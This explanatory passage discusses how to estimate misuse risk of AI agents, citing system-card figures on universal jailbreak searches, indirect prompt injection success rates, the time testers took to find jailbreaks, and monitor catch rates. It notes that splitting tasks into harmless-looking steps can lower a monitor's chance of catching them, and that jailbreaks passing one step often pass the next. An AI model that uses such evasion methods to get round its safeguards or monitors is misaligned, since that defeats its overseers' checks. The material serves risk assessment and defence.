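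A test in the GPT-5.6 card covers more of the estimate. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark that scores completed tasks and can take hundreds of tool calls.

With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, which suggests that the safeguards stopped about 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The rate fell to 0% after OpenAI made further repairs against this specific attack, so that figure gives little indication of how the system would handle a new one.

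OpenAI's clearest figures for different numbers of attempts are for indirect prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also plots results for 1 and 10 attempts, so an assessor can choose the number that fits the threat.

Reports of zero successes also need to state the attack budget. In another injection test, an automated attacker repeatedly refined emails to dots, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.1% per attempt. But the attempts came from only 100 chains, in which each attempt built on the one before. A test of 100 chains could easily show no successes even if 2% of chains would succeed.

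Anthropic's system cards also separate tests of multi-turn requests from tests of agent misuse. The agent misuse tests cover malicious use of Claude Code, malicious computer use and influence campaigns run by agents. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to the earlier models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in its resistance to malicious attacks in agentic settings.

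These comparisons help a customer decide whether an upgrade makes things worse. They can't go directly into the estimate, because "about as well as" the previous model could mean a failure rate of 1% or 20%.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to measuring an attacker's effort. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber security in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. Some worked for long agent tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's abilities.

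Unlike real attackers, the institute could read the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and could see immediately how the safeguards classified each attempt. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The security news site SC Media reports that the institute needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Extending it to multi-step agent work took about two days of testing. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, took five days with a custom harness to get Opus 4.8, running with an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability.

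The testers had different access and different goals, so these times are a poor basis for ranking the companies. The times also don't account for the number of people involved, or whether an ordinary account would have been blocked after that many suspicious requests. Still, the gap between a few hours and two days for Fable suggests that a jailbreak that gets one answer may need substantial extra work before it works on an agent throughout a long task.

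Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, the attempts in the estimate are no longer independent. If two days of work cost £1,600 and the jailbreak works on 100 tasks, the search adds £16 to the cost of each. Anyone who receives a copy pays nothing for the search. The total harm then depends on how many people use the jailbreak before the developer blocks it, so the time to discovery is much more informative when reported with the time to repair.

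OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each one. On a difficult test set, its GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. If an attack needed five steps and the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each, about 0.03% of attacks would go undetected.

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the independence assumption. A jailbreak that gets past the monitor at one step may well get past it at the next, and the institute's jailbreaks for long agent tasks suggest this happens. Splitting a task into harmless-looking steps would also lower the monitor's chance of catching each one. A chain of safeguards still helps, but probably far less than multiplying the individual rates implies.

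### What frameworks and the law require

Companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cyber security if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, which requires safeguards even for use inside the company. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds.

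A threshold determines when a developer needs strong safeguards, but it doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate. OpenAI assesses whole operations and campaigns, including harmless-looking steps combined across sessions, accounts and products. This is the right scope for assessing session splitting. OpenAI's leaders judged Astra's safeguards sufficient based on an internal report. The company publishes only a summary because the details could help attackers, so outsiders can't check the judgement by repeating the estimate.

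The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to match the skill of likely attackers in their tests and to use scaffolding and tools like those they expect in deployment. They also agree to make their safeguards robust to jailbreaking.

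The code thus covers several of the conditions developers have to state for a test to be useful. It doesn't set a standard number of turns or restarts, so two developers could follow it and still publish success rates that can't be compared. These duties fall on the model's developer, so they don't require the online shop to test its own refund agent, even though the shop decides what the agent may do.

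### Whether test results predict real harm

Tests can make an attack look easier than it would be. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known browser flaws into working exploits, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different one and used that. On a newer set of flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its top success rate was 31.5%. The two tests are also scored differently, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

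Well-defended targets are harder still. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An assessor who relied on the completion rate from the easiest of these tests would greatly overestimate the danger to a well-protected system.

Tests can also underestimate risk because real attackers can keep trying for longer than the test budget allowed, combine methods that the testers tried separately, and look for an unpatched system or a stolen account.

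Some laboratory methods predict how a model will behave once deployed. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the forecast with how often that model had actually broken the rules in use. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations.

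A simulation with fixed user messages gives good evidence about ordinary use but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because an attacker can't respond to what the new model writes. The method also predicts only how often the model gives forbidden answers, not what people do with them. For deliberate attacks, benchmark results seem more reliable for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting the number of victims. Developers could improve their predictions by publishing them before release and later comparing them with confirmed incidents.

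### Help the attacker could get elsewhere

Some of the harm that involves an agent would have happened without it. Brown and colleagues measured uplift against a weak model working alone, but in its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic compares the model's help with any other source, such as a search engine. If attackers succeed with probability q₁ using the agent and q₀ using the best alternative, the extra harm is

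N · (q₁ − q₀) · L

Suppose 30% of attackers would succeed with the agent and 25% with a freely available model. Among 100 attackers, the agent adds only five successes, because 25 attackers would have succeeded with the freely available model.

Almost any model can look harmless, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose two companies offer equally helpful models, and attackers succeed 30% of the time with either model and 10% of the time without them. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, yet the two together raise the success rate by 20 points. A company deciding whether to release one model can reasonably compare it with what is already available, but a regulator writing a rule for every company should use the 10% success rate as the baseline.

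The baseline also rises as free models improve, which lowers the measured uplift of a commercial model even though the number of successful attacks may be increasing. An attacker who would have succeeded anyway may now need a day instead of a month, which leaves time for more attacks. Comparing success rates alone will miss this increase in N.

An attacker's alternatives matter much less when the agent has special access. An attacker can look up chemistry in a textbook or get code from an uncensored model, but no other model can issue refunds from a shop's account. The shop should attribute nearly all of its losses from fraudulent refunds to its agent, unless the attacker could have deceived an employee just as easily.

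### One assessment or many

Testing every configuration soon becomes impractical. An operator with three channels, four sets of tools, two memory settings and five model versions has 120 combinations, and each needs enough runs to detect rare failures.

Some scaffold changes make little difference to how well safeguards work. OpenAI ran Astra in both the dots scaffold and its coding scaffold, Codex, to check whether its safeguards worked equally well. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red teaming in both scaffolds. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% of requests in dots and 85% in Codex. This supports reusing some test results across similar products, at least when one company runs both with the same safeguards.

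A single assessment is harder to justify when the configurations differ more. Gringras estimated the reliability of one combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, and concluded that such a score shouldn't be used to decide whether to deploy a model. In the Daybreak Blue results, changing one access setting took Astra from refusing nearly all exploit requests to completing nearly all of them.

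A sensible compromise is for the developer to test the model thoroughly once, including its most permissive settings, and for each operator to test the weakest configuration an attacker could realistically reach. The operator can repeat the test whenever one of the five factors changes, for example when the agent gains a new tool, starts sharing memory between users, or no longer needs approval for an action.

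Operators should also test each new model version. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the Astra card within four weeks of publishing it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a further addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. If a supplier updates the model automatically, the operator may be relying on test results for a version it no longer runs.
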